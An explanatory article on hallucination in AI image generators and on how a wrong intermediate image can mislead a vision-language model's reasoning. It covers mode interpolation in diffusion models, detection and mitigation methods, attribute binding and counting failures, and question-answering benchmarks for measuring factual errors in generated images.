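# Hallucination in generated images and how visual errors compound reasoning errors in language models

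## What hallucination means in text and in images

In artificial intelligence, *hallucination* means output that is unsupported by the model's input or by the facts. A chatbot hallucinates when it names the wrong prize-winner, and an image generator hallucinates when it draws pears for a prompt that asked for peaches. Both kinds of error can occur together in systems that draw a picture partway through a task and then use it as evidence.

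*Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model received a question and a photograph containing a small blue stool. Before answering, the model wrote a short description of a picture that would help. An image generator drew that picture with a large white stool in place of the blue one, and the model answered from the drawing. An answer about a large white stool would be correct for the drawing but wrong for the photograph.

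### Faithfulness and factuality

A model's output can fail on *faithfulness*, which is agreement with what the model received (a prompt, a document, an input image), or on *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction for text. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies it to images and counts a conflict with either standard as hallucination, whether the model is describing an image or generating one.

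A summary is unfaithful if it contradicts its source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. The pears drawn in place of peaches are the same kind of error in a picture. Text can also be factually wrong when there is no source document to contradict. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that answers "Haruki Murakami" when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Chen and colleagues show the visual counterpart, a generated picture of a laser beam that enters a block of glass without bending. The picture is wrong even if the prompt doesn't mention refraction.

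A summary can be factual but unfaithful if it adds a true fact missing from the article, or faithful but false if it copies the article's mistake. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that reply a hallucination, while one who studies general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues conclude that calling an output a hallucination means little until someone has specified a reference world (the source of truth for the task), which parts of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

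That last item matters for the stool because once the drawing is in the conversation, the model has two pictures that disagree. An answer to a question about the photograph should be judged against the photograph, so calling the stool white is a hallucination even though it matches the drawing.

Researchers also disagree over whether an unverifiable claim is a hallucination. The formal definition by Liu and colleagues counts an output as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world, and labels claims that the reference world leaves open "unknown". The guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), written for people who mark errors in models' image descriptions, are stricter. Calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" generally counts as a hallucination because nothing in the image supports it, while "a street in Paris" is acceptable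 if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The stricter rule seems better for images used as evidence, since an unsupported detail can mislead a reader long before anyone refutes it.

Not every mistake is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues treat planning errors separately: in these, the model describes the situation correctly but chooses a poor action. For example, a model that asks to enlarge the wrong corner of a photograph has planned badly but has not yet asserted anything false.

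### How the models work

A *language model* produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far, and one of them becomes the next piece of text. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

*Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes basic training as raising the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. The formula has no separate term for truth, so the model produces a true sentence when the true continuation is also the probable one.

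Models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called *chain of thought*. In the product above, later tokens depend on every step already written, so correct steps can help the model reach the right answer, but a wrong step can also lead to further errors.

Most leading image generators work differently. A *text-to-image generator* turns a written prompt, sometimes along with an input picture, into a new picture, and the usual kind is a *diffusion model*. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes two processes. The forward process spoils a training picture by adding a little random noise at each of many steps:

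xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here xₜ is the picture after step t, ε is fresh random noise, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise to mix in. After enough steps, no trace of the original remains. The network has to learn the reverse process. During training, it receives a noisy picture and the step number, estimates the noise, and is penalized by the squared difference between its estimate and the noise that was added.

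The generator makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing some of what the network estimates to be noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into numbers that steer every step. To save computation, many generators run these steps on a compressed version of the image and expand the result at the end. An input photograph can also steer the process, but the basic procedure still generates a whole new picture, without copying the parts of the photograph that the prompt didn't ask to change.

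A *vision-language model* works in the other direction, taking images as input and answering in text. Zhao and colleagues describe it as having three parts. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers (features), a connector converts those into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model writes its reply token by token, with the picture as part of the context. In the standard arrangement, the encoder processes the picture once. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls this an information bottleneck, because all later reasoning happens in text and can draw only on that first encoding.

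A *unified multimodal model* can both read and generate images as well as text. Designs vary, and *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them by how the picture comes out:

- Chameleon converts images into tokens and predicts them one after another, exactly as it predicts words.
- BAGEL runs text and images through one transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, but produces the image by diffusion.
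- Qwen-Image has a vision-language model process the request and pass its internal representation to a diffusion network, which draws.

A unified model can still use partly separate components for reading and drawing images. Janus, another unified model, has two specialised visual pathways that feed a shared transformer, according to *How and What to Imagine?* (2026). So even when one model does both, it may make mistakes when drawing something that it can read correctly.

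### The loop with an intermediate image

An *intermediate image* is a picture that a model generates during its reasoning and then reads. Papers also call it a "helper image" or "visual thought". Yu and colleagues describe the simplest version of the process. The vision-language model receives the question and the original images, and is told not to answer yet. It first writes a *drawing instruction* of one or two sentences, which they call a hint, such as "rotate the first image to the right by 30 degrees." A generator draws the picture from the instruction and the input. The model then answers with the question, the original images, its own instruction and the new image in its context. The vision-language model and the generator can be separate systems joined in a pipeline, or one unified model can do both jobs.

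The cycle can also repeat. A chain with N images has N + 1 blocks of text around them, and in the training examples of *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) each later block describes what the last picture makes explicit, ties it back to the inputs, and either plans another view or concludes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, write such a chain as

(t₁, v₁, t₂, v₂, …, v_K, t_K₊₁)

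where each t is a stretch of text, each v a generated image, and everything depends on everything before it. They split each stretch of text by its function. The model first extracts the state of the scene from the previous image, then reasons about that state and decides what should happen next, and then encodes the intended new state as a drawing instruction.

We can locate a failure by comparing three scenes: the one the instruction intended, the one the image shows, and the one the model takes from the image. In a perfect cycle, all three are the same. If the image does not show what the instruction asked for, that is a *generation error*. If the model draws a wrong conclusion from the image, even a correct image, that is a *reading error*. Suppose the instruction meant the blue stool in the photograph, but the drawing shows a white one. That is a generation error, and a model that reports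 a white stool has read the drawing correctly. The model would have to compare the drawing with the photograph to find the error, because reading the drawing better would not help.

The generator may also exactly follow an instruction that was useless from the start. This is a planning error in Liu and colleagues' terms, and it leaves no visible defect in the picture.

### Crops, program-drawn diagrams and generated images

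Generating an image from scratch is one of several ways to bring a new picture into a chain of thought. Su and colleagues compare them using the example of fitting a larger sofa into a cluttered room. A model can call a measuring tool and learn that the gap is 1.5 metres and the sofa needs 2. It can write a short program that draws a floor plan, with each piece of furniture as a shape, and try out arrangements. Or it can generate a realistic picture of the room with the new sofa in place.

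A crop of a photograph contains the photograph's own pixels, and enlarging it interpolates between them but adds no objects. OpenAI's *thinking with images* (2025) describes how o3 and o4-mini, since retired from ChatGPT, cropped, zoomed and rotated the user's picture within the chain of thought. When a program draws a diagram, it computes the lines from the numbers in its code, which anyone can inspect. Each part of a generated image is the network's estimate of what such a picture would look like, so neither a photograph's pixels nor inspectable code guarantees its content.

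Exact copying does not rule out error. Su and colleagues describe a model that tries to zoom in on a product to identify its material, but crops the wooden table underneath instead and then produces a coherent analysis of wood grain. The crop shows the table accurately, but it is the wrong region. Similarly, a floor plan drawn exactly from a wrong measurement shows a room with the wrong dimensions. A check can find both errors because one is in the choice of region and the other is in a number.

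Models need to generate images because some useful pictures do not exist yet. Cropping a photo of the room, for example, cannot show the new sofa in it. In *Thinking with Generated Images*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason that models that can only transform the user's picture are too limited for design or visual foresight. Su and colleagues go further and suggest that a generated picture can test a plan, because a physically impossible plan would produce a visibly nonsensical image. This works only to the extent that the generator has learned the relevant physics. The laser beam that goes straight through the glass is physically impossible, but a viewer who does not think about refraction could easily miss the error.

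Generating an image also requires invention. A sentence can mention a stool without giving its colour, but a colour picture has to show the stool with some colour, size and position, so the generator fills in whatever the prompt doesn't specify. In an illustration, this is what the user wants. Computer vision researchers even used "hallucination" for a desirable effect, as Chen and colleagues recount, first in super-resolution, where a program adds plausible detail to a blurry image, and later in inpainting, where it fills a hole. If a request for a bowl of apples also produces some oranges, the picture may still suit a cookbook, even though this is the sort of bias-driven addition for which Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, reserve the word.

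The same oranges are a defect if the next step is to count the fruit. A picture used as evidence represents a particular situation, and a plausible detail that doesn't belong to it is worse than a blank because it looks like an observation. The clearest cases are in medicine. For nuclear medicine scans, *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) makes realism, which is a strength in an illustration, part of the definition of the harm. It recommends using "hallucination" only for abnormalities or artifacts that look realistic and highly plausible but are false when compared with a reference scan.

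An intermediate image is evidence in this sense, but the model that generates it was usually trained for illustration. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) points out that developers train most text-to-image models on broad collections of pictures and optimise them for general-purpose image generation, not structured reasoning.

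## How image generators produce content that nothing supports

An image generator can draw a hand with six fingers even if every hand in its training data had five. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-studied explanation, *mode interpolation*. A mode is a cluster of similar training examples, and the generator interpolates when it produces something between two clusters, where there were no training examples. Invented objects, misplaced colours, wrong counts and misspelled signs mostly have other causes.

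### Mode interpolation

A hand photographed from the back has its thumb on the left or on the right. A generator can produce a mixture of the two that no photograph shows, such as a hand with two thumbs. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*.

The mechanism is easiest to see with numbers in place of pictures. Suppose the training data contain only two values, −1 and +1, equally often. The network receives a noisy value x, which is one of the two plus random noise with variance 0.04, and has to estimate the clean value. (Estimating the noise comes to the same thing, since subtracting the noise from x leaves the clean value.) Training penalizes squared error, so the ideal estimate is the average of the two possible answers, weighted by how probable each is given x. For Gaussian noise the odds are

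P(+1 | x) / P(−1 | x) = exp(2x / 0.04)

and the weighted average is therefore

ideal estimate = P(+1 | x) − P(−1 | x) = tanh(x / 0.04)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. At x = 0.1 the ideal estimate is tanh(2.5) = 0.99, so the clean value was almost certainly +1. The whole switch from −0.9 to +0.9 happens while x moves from about −0.06 to +0.06.

Neural networks struggle to learn jumps this sharp and tend to learn a gentler slope. If the learned curve is one-fifth as steep, the estimate at x = 0.1 is tanh(0.5) = 0.46, a value that never occurred in the data. The range of inputs that produce such in-between estimates is five times wider.

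The generator takes many steps, so later ones can still carry a sample to +1 after a bad estimate. But the ideal curve gets steeper as the noise falls, which makes the network's approximation worst near the end. Few steps then remain to correct errors, so a sample can finish in the gap.

Papers on the subject usually describe the curve in terms of the *score*, which gives the direction and strength with which a noisy sample should move toward more probable data. In this example the score is (estimate − x) / 0.04. At x = 0.1 it is about 22 for the ideal curve and 9 for the smooth one, so the learned score pulls the sample out of the gap less than half as strongly as it should.

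Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample to which the true data distribution gives zero or negligible probability. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million samples, some of which fell in the gaps between the curves. This happened less often with more training data, with more denoising steps, and when they moved the third curve's centre from 3 to 4. With 25 clusters on a two-dimensional grid, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbouring clusters. When they replaced the learned score with the true one, samples no longer appeared between clusters.

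Their next dataset consisted of small black-and-white images with three columns, for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared at most once per image, with probability one half. About 5% of the generated images broke this rule, for instance by showing two squares. These squares were solid, whereas averaging the pixels of two training images with squares at different heights would give two faint grey squares. The blending took place in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom.

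For a realistic case, they trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. It generated sharp, well-lit hands, some with missing fingers and some with six to eight. This result counts against the common suggestion that generators fail at hands only because hands in ordinary photographs are small or partly hidden. It is weaker evidence for interpolation, because the decisive test requires the true score, which nobody knows for photographs of hands.

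### Detecting a hallucination from the denoising path

At every step the generator has a current estimate of the finished image. For a sample near a cluster, that estimate soon stops changing. For a sample in the gap, a small movement can change the estimate a great deal, as the steep part of the tanh curve shows. Aithal and colleagues turned this into a detector that measures the variance of the estimate over a chosen window of steps:

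Hal = average over the window of (estimate at step t − mean estimate)²

A high value indicates a probable hallucination. On the synthetic datasets, the detector removed over 95% of hallucinations while keeping 96% of valid samples. It also slowed the degradation of a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Without filtering, the interpolated samples multiplied, and by the twentieth model the 25 clusters had almost merged into one.

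Hands were harder for the detector. In a manually labelled set of 88 good and 40 bad hands, it removed 80% of the bad ones (32) and kept 81% of the good ones, which means it also discarded about 17 good hands.

Later tests gave mixed results on how well the method transfers. When Triaridis and colleagues discarded the tenth of images with the highest variance, they removed only 9% of hallucinations on hands and 12% on a shapes dataset, about what discarding a tenth at random would achieve. They sampled in 25 steps, while the original shapes experiment used 1,000, and 25 steps may produce too few estimates for a useful variance. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, found that the detector separated good hands from bad ones well, but only with the best window for that dataset. Choosing that window requires labelled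 images, which someone screening a single new picture doesn't have.

A different signal, the local intrinsic dimension, worked better. It is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary while remaining something the model would generate. A hand can vary in skin tone or angle. If a generated hand can also vary in its number of fingers, it has an extra way to vary that real hands lack, so the estimated dimension goes up.

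### Tests and rival explanations

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the smoothing explanation by intervening on it. They penalized large weights in the network, which makes the learned score smoother, and hallucinations increased. Shrinking the training set had the same two effects. They also derived a lower limit on how much probability the model gives to a point outside the data:

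p(x) ≥ C · exp(−S·δ − L·δ²/2)

Here δ is the distance from the nearest dense region, C is the model's density at that region's edge, S is the score's maximum size, and L is its maximum rate of change. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the limit. The link is weaker for images of hands, where error in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinations.

The sampling method also affects hallucination. The original procedure, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step. A popular faster one, DDIM, adds none, so the starting noise determines the picture. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sample generated without fresh noise can become stuck near the midpoint between two clusters even if the score is exact. In the example above, the ideal estimate at x = 0.001 is only 0.025, so the push away from the centre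 is weak at first. Without fresh noise to move the sample off the midpoint, that push may not have time to grow.

They present this as a correction to the view that smoothing alone is responsible, but it may be more of an addition. With an exact score and no numerical error, the two procedures should produce the same distribution, as the paper notes, so very few samples can then be trapped. The large difference in their experiments came from a trained network with an imperfect score. Most likely, smoothing puts samples in the gap and DDIM fails to get them out. More DDIM steps did not eliminate the difference, but a few noisy steps at the end reduced hallucinations.

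Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, found the same advantage for fresh noise on images. DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, drew the wrong number of fingers in 10.8% of hands, compared with 14.6% for DDIM at 100 steps. Going from 25 to 100 DDIM steps reduced the share of hands too deformed to count from 18.1% to 10.6%, but raised the share of all hands with a wrong count from 13.0% to 14.6%. Much of that rise occurred because more hands could be counted. The error rate among countable hands hardly moved, from 15.8% to 16.3%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large text-to-image generator, showed similar trends.

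*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) instead attributes extra fingers and limbs to networks using too small an area of the image late in denoising, when each patch depends on surroundings only about five pixels across. A patch can then develop into an arm or a trouser leg without any information about how many the picture already contains. The theory closely predicted the output of small networks trained on pictures of clothing, including the errors. Both explanations could be right, since a network that works patch by patch also approximates the true score poorly.

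Smoothing is also useful, because a network that learned the exact score of its training set would only reproduce training pictures. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows how a smoothed score lets a model fill in the space between examples, and argues that this is where new images come from. Interpolating between hands with different skin tones produces a realistic hand. A remedy for hallucination therefore has to suppress only the interpolations that produce errors.

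### Remedies inside the generator

Several groups have tried to do this during training or sampling, and most have tested their methods on images of hands. The percentages below come from different generators and judges, so each row is comparable only with its own baseline.

| Source | Change to the generator | Faulty hands | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhosale and colleagues | A training penalty on overly smooth scores | 23.3% to 5.2% working on pixels; 19.7% to 16.5% working on compressed images | Retraining or fine-tuning |
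| Triaridis and colleagues | Dynamic Guidance: each step steers toward the class the sample currently most resembles | 45% fewer | A classifier; some classes appear too often |
| Fu and colleagues | The model learns to generate an outline mask together with each hand | 16.0% to 9.7% with a wrong finger count | Masks for training; a worse standard image-quality score |
| Sobieski and colleagues | Late steps steer toward a lower intrinsic dimension | 29.3% to 9.0% | Settings that need tuning |

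These gains don't always carry over to other generators. When Sobieski and colleagues applied Dynamic Guidance to their own hand model, 29.7% of hands were faulty, no better than the 29.3% without it. *RODS*, a 2025 sampling method that intervenes when the denoising path looks unstable, lowered the figure only to 25.8%. Sobieski and colleagues' own method helped much less with animal faces than with hands, lowering errors from 6.9% to 5.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

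The effect of Dynamic Guidance on diversity is also disputed. Bhosale and colleagues conclude that it makes a model repeat a narrow range of images, because it covered only 0.23 of the variety in a large photograph collection on one measure, against 0.51 for their method. But most of that gap seems to come from the underlying model, since Triaridis and colleagues report that the generator used for Dynamic Guidance scored just 0.26 on that measure before any guidance.

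Evidence on large text-to-image generators is thin. Triaridis and colleagues note that a prompt such as "a horse in a field" leaves the pose open, so the generator can produce something between a galloping horse and one lying down, with malformed legs. In the version of their method for text prompts, a vision-language model examines the partly generated image and switches to a more specific prompt that matches it. When 18 participants judged images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old model, the perceived hallucination rate fell from 52.7% to 45.3%. On the newer Stable Diffusion XL, Sobieski and colleagues reduced the share of faulty images from 77.1% to 53.1% in a test of 64 images, using a prompt chosen because it often produced bad hands. No single setting worked for every image. A high intrinsic dimension may indicate an extra finger or a normal hand in front of a complicated background.

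Researchers are still working on both detection and correction. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the score's second derivative to strengthen the score between clusters. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) and *When to Lock Attention* (2026) apply the idea of mode interpolation to video.

### Typical objects and details

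A generator can also err by adding ordinary details that the prompt didn't ask for. In Kasaei and Rohban's example, "a horse" may consistently come with a rider. "A doctor" tends to produce a man in a white coat, "a wedding cake" a tall white one with tiers, and "a man and a dog" a man holding a leash. They sort such additions into objects, attributes and relations.

An image generator can add unsupported content because of its training data. It learns which pictures go with which words, so if most pictures captioned "horse" also contain a rider, a faithful sample from that distribution will usually contain one too. Approximating the score more accurately would not remove the rider. Such a picture lies well inside the training distribution, so it isn't a hallucination by the definition that Aithal and colleagues use, and there is no reason to expect the unstable denoising path that the detector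 looks for. Whether the rider is an error depends on the prompt or the input photograph, and the detector checks neither.

Kasaei and Rohban wrote a position paper with examples but no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often current generators add such things.

### Attributes on the wrong object

A generator asked for a red cube and a blue ball may draw a blue cube and a red ball. Researchers call this a failure of *binding*, and many look for the cause first in the text encoder. The Stable Diffusion family has long used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. That task rarely requires much grammar, because the words "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" are usually enough to pick out the right picture, even without knowing which object is red.

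*TIE* (2026) finds that CLIP's output can represent requested concepts only weakly and connect attributes only weakly to their objects. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) compares encoders indirectly by adding instructions about where each object should go. These instructions improved colour binding only about a third as much in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, as in Sana, whose encoder is a language model. The paper suggests this is because the language model can represent the instructions and CLIP can't, but the two generators also differ in other ways.

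Binding errors seem to have causes beyond the text encoder. Newer generators often combine CLIP with T5, an encoder trained on text alone, yet *ORCA* (2026) reports that the errors persist. Its explanation is that information about which colour belongs to which object reaches the generator in a form shaped by language, and the training objective never directly rewards the network for aligning that form with what it draws.

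Image generators have particular trouble with similar objects. Given a prompt for four airmen, one smiling and one wearing glasses, a generator may draw three men, swap the features, or give everyone glasses. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025) calls this "entity collapse" and attributes it to drawing the whole scene in a single pass. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) improves the rendering of rare concepts, such as unusual combinations, but still lets attributes leak between objects. Binding attributes to the right objects was therefore unsolved in open generators in late 2026. These studies are a poor guide to the best closed systems, which may use different encoders and much more training.

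### Wrong counts

Image generators draw extra fingers when the prompt doesn't mention a number, and they also get the count wrong when it does, as with a prompt for twenty cream pitchers. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested how the number word affects the images produced by five open models. They fixed the starting noise, changed only the number, and had people who hadn't seen the prompts count the objects in 3,088 images.

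For requests of two to eight objects, the larger request produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the pairs of images whose counts differed. For requests of 12 to 25, the figure was 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 47% for FLUX.1-dev, close to the 50% expected if the requested number had no consistent effect. The newer FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image reached 73% and 78%, so they follow large numbers roughly, as a person guessing would. When asked for more than ten objects, the five models drew the requested number in 0% to 21% of images.

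In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a word for a large number reached the network and affected the first denoising steps, but it changed the count about as much as a new random seed would, and in no particular direction. Neither amplifying the word's influence nor fine-tuning on counted crowds helped. But when Yue and Vance started the denoising from a noisy grid that already contained the right number of objects, 59% of images had the requested count, compared with 4% from the prompt alone.

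Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, propose one reason why layout matters. Suppose a picture has M places where an object could appear separately, and the generator puts n objects into places at random. Two objects in the same place merge into one. The expected number lost is approximately

n(n − 1) / (2M)

which grows with the square of n. With 200 places, a request for 10 objects loses about 0.2 on average, and a request for 50 loses nearly 6. A grid prevents collisions, and among the layouts they requested, grids did give the most accurate counts.

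Collisions can't fully explain the wrong counts. They only remove objects, while generators sometimes draw too many. If collisions were the only cause, requests for more objects would still produce more of them, yet FLUX.1-dev typically drew one or two objects when asked for thirty.

Commercial systems also miscount objects. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five, using a score where 1 is a perfect count. On prompts for a single category of object, the best system scored below 0.75 when asked for up to 25 objects, and all five scored 0.16 or less when asked for 76 to 100. The images were collected between January 2025 and July 2026, and the OpenAI images came from DALL-E 3, so the results understate what the newest systems can do. Having a language model write the correct number into the drawing instruction doesn't remove the problem, because the generator still has to draw that many objects.

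### Lettering and world knowledge

Generated signs and labels often contain well-formed letters in a meaningless order. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, attribute this to networks denoising each symbol almost independently of the others. They trained models on images of four handwritten digits in which the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two. The models soon drew clean digits, but the two sums differed in most of the generated images.

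To find out why, they measured how strongly the network's output for one digit depended on that digit's own region, as a share of its dependence on the whole image. For a U-Net, a common design for image generators, the share stayed above 0.75 throughout training. A transformer eventually used more of the image, and about 90% of its images followed the rule, but nearly all of these repeated combinations from the training set. Fewer than 0.5% of its images showed a new valid combination.

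Knowing one digit barely helps you predict any other single digit, and the rule appears only when you consider all four. Neighbouring letters in a word predict each other fairly well, so this experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty of writing a word. Lu and colleagues also checked their explanation on FLUX1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Newer generators exist, and the explanation doesn't establish how often they get signs and labels wrong.

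The digit experiment also helps to explain failures of world knowledge. A generator can learn how things look without learning the rules that govern them. Bhosale and colleagues trained models on 190,000 pictures of legal chess positions. A model that worked directly on pixels drew illegal positions 71% of the time, and one that worked on compressed images did so 12% of the time. The difference suggests that the generator's design matters as well as the rule's difficulty. Drawing a beam of light that passes straight through glass is the same kind of error, but it breaks a rule of physics instead of a rule of chess.

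Image generators sometimes lack knowledge of a concept because their training data contains too few examples of it. Earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite found that diffusion models struggle with concepts that have fewer than 10,000 training images. Changing the sampling procedure cannot supply the appearance of a rare animal or local building that the model never learned. Benchmarks of factual accuracy measure how often these gaps appear in generated images.

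### Edits that change more than the request

Because a generator redraws the whole picture, an edit can also change things that nobody asked it to change. In one simple method, the program adds noise to the photograph and then denoises it under the new prompt. The noisy version is

xₜ = √a · photograph + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise increases. At a = 0.25 the photograph has a weight of 0.5 and the noise 0.87. Large shapes survive this, but small print, distant faces and fine texture mostly do not, and the generator replaces them with plausible substitutes. Less noise would protect them, but it would also leave the generator less freedom to make the requested change.

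Other editors give the network the clean photograph as an additional input. The network can then copy details from it, but it has to learn to do this, and nothing forces the copy to be exact. Generators that work on a compressed image also lose some detail when they compress and expand it, even where the edit should have no effect. Because the prompt influences every part of the picture, an instruction about one object can also alter another.

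Yue and Vance studied new images rather than edits, but they show how sensitive the rest of a picture can be to the wording of a prompt. They kept the starting noise fixed and changed "a photo of" to "a photograph of". When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was asked to draw 12 or more objects, this meaningless change altered the count by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Writing the number in digits had a similar effect but left the composition largely intact, so a viewer glancing at the two pictures could miss the different count.

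A reliable fix for local edits is to mark the region to change and restore the original pixels everywhere else. A person or program has to choose the region correctly, and the fix fails when the request affects the whole picture. If a model prompts the generator for the photograph from a different angle, there are no original pixels to restore, so the generator has to redraw the blue stool and everything around it.

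## Measuring hallucination in generated images

Most automated measures of hallucination in images use question answering. A program turns the prompt, or a list of reference facts, into short questions with known answers. A vision-language model, called the *judge*, answers them from the generated image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the known ones. An older method, CLIPScore, uses CLIP to compute how similar the whole image is to the whole prompt. Its single score doesn't show which detail is wrong, and CLIP is poor at counting.

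### From a prompt to a score

*TIFA* (2023), an early question-answering metric, generates its questions from the prompt alone. In *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, Lim, Choi and Shim (2024) use the prompt "A molecule of methane" to show how this misses factual errors. TIFA's language model picks out the words "molecule" and "methane" and writes questions such as "Is there a molecule in the image?" Nearly any picture of a molecule passes, even one with the wrong number of atoms.

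Their own metric, I-HallA, uses five questions based on facts about methane, which has one carbon atom surrounded by four hydrogen atoms. The questions test details such as the number of atoms and the structure of the molecule. In a picture by DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator from 2023, the outer atoms were equally far from the central one, so the judge's answer to the question about their position matched the reference answer. The judge's other four answers did not match, so the picture scored 1/5 = 0.2.

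The score for a whole benchmark is an average over prompts:

score = average over all prompts of (matching answers / questions for that prompt)

Questions taken from the prompt test an image's faithfulness, and those taken from reference facts test its factuality. Faithfulness has received more attention. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists 11 benchmarks for generated images, and only three cover factuality.

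### I-HallA

To build the benchmark, ten graduate students took 200 prompts from three science and two history textbooks and found a true image for each, usually the textbook's own figure. The prompts fall into nine categories: physics, biology, earth science, and six combinations of region and period in history. They then generated images with five models and, for each prompt and model, kept the image all ten agreed was most clearly wrong.

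GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, explained what made each true image correct and what was wrong with the DALL-E 3 image for the same prompt. The students edited these explanations and kept only the parts that all ten accepted. GPT-4o then used the edited explanations to write five multiple-choice questions per prompt, 1,000 in all, which the students reviewed. The most common questions are about whether something is present (216), followed by questions about the scene (172) and shapes (157). Another 102 involve counting.

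GPT-4o also served as the judge. The strict score in the table counts a prompt as correct only if all five answers match.

| Images | Science | History | Science, strict | History, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.353 | 0.535 | 0.033 | 0.110 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.533 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.336 | 0.540 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.398 | 0.579 | 0.077 | 0.110 |
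| DALL-E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 | 0.227 | 0.133 |
| True images | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.517 | 0.533 |

Random guessing among five options would score 0.2, so the older models did only modestly better than chance in science. But the students had picked each model's worst images, so the scores don't reflect its typical output.

The true images should have scored 1, but GPT-4o got about one question in seven wrong on them, which Lim and colleagues attribute to flaws in the questions or in the judge. These errors lower the strict score more because it requires all five answers to match. If each answer independently has a 0.86 chance of matching, all five match with probability 0.86⁵ = 0.47, close to the 0.52 that true science images received. DALL-E 3's strict science score of 0.227 is therefore better compared with 0.52 than with 1.

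As a check on GPT-4o's scoring, 53 people answered the same questions about ten images, of which four were factual, three came from DALL-E 3 and three came from Stable Diffusion XL. Their average scores ranked the images in nearly the same order as GPT-4o's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical order. Because there were only ten images, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.8 to 0.99 by a standard approximation. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o answered the questions about these images much as people do. It doesn't test whether the five questions cover the facts that matter, because the participants didn't see the prompts and answered questions that had already been written.

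### Factuality of current generators

All five generators in the I-HallA study are now old. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 99 of the study's science prompts and 99 of its history prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 90.8 out of 100 in science and 87.8 in history. FLUX.2-dev, an open model, scored 63.2 and 76.9, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 51.3 and 68.9. These scores can't be compared with the old ones to measure progress, because FAGER uses different questions and a different judge, and gives half a mark when the judge can't determine the answer.

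FAGER also separates facts from drawing conventions. A water molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom in a bent arrangement, but the red oxygen in many textbooks is only a convention. Facts can depend on a date in the prompt. An image of the Statue of Liberty in 1890 should show it as copper-brown, because its green coating had not yet formed.

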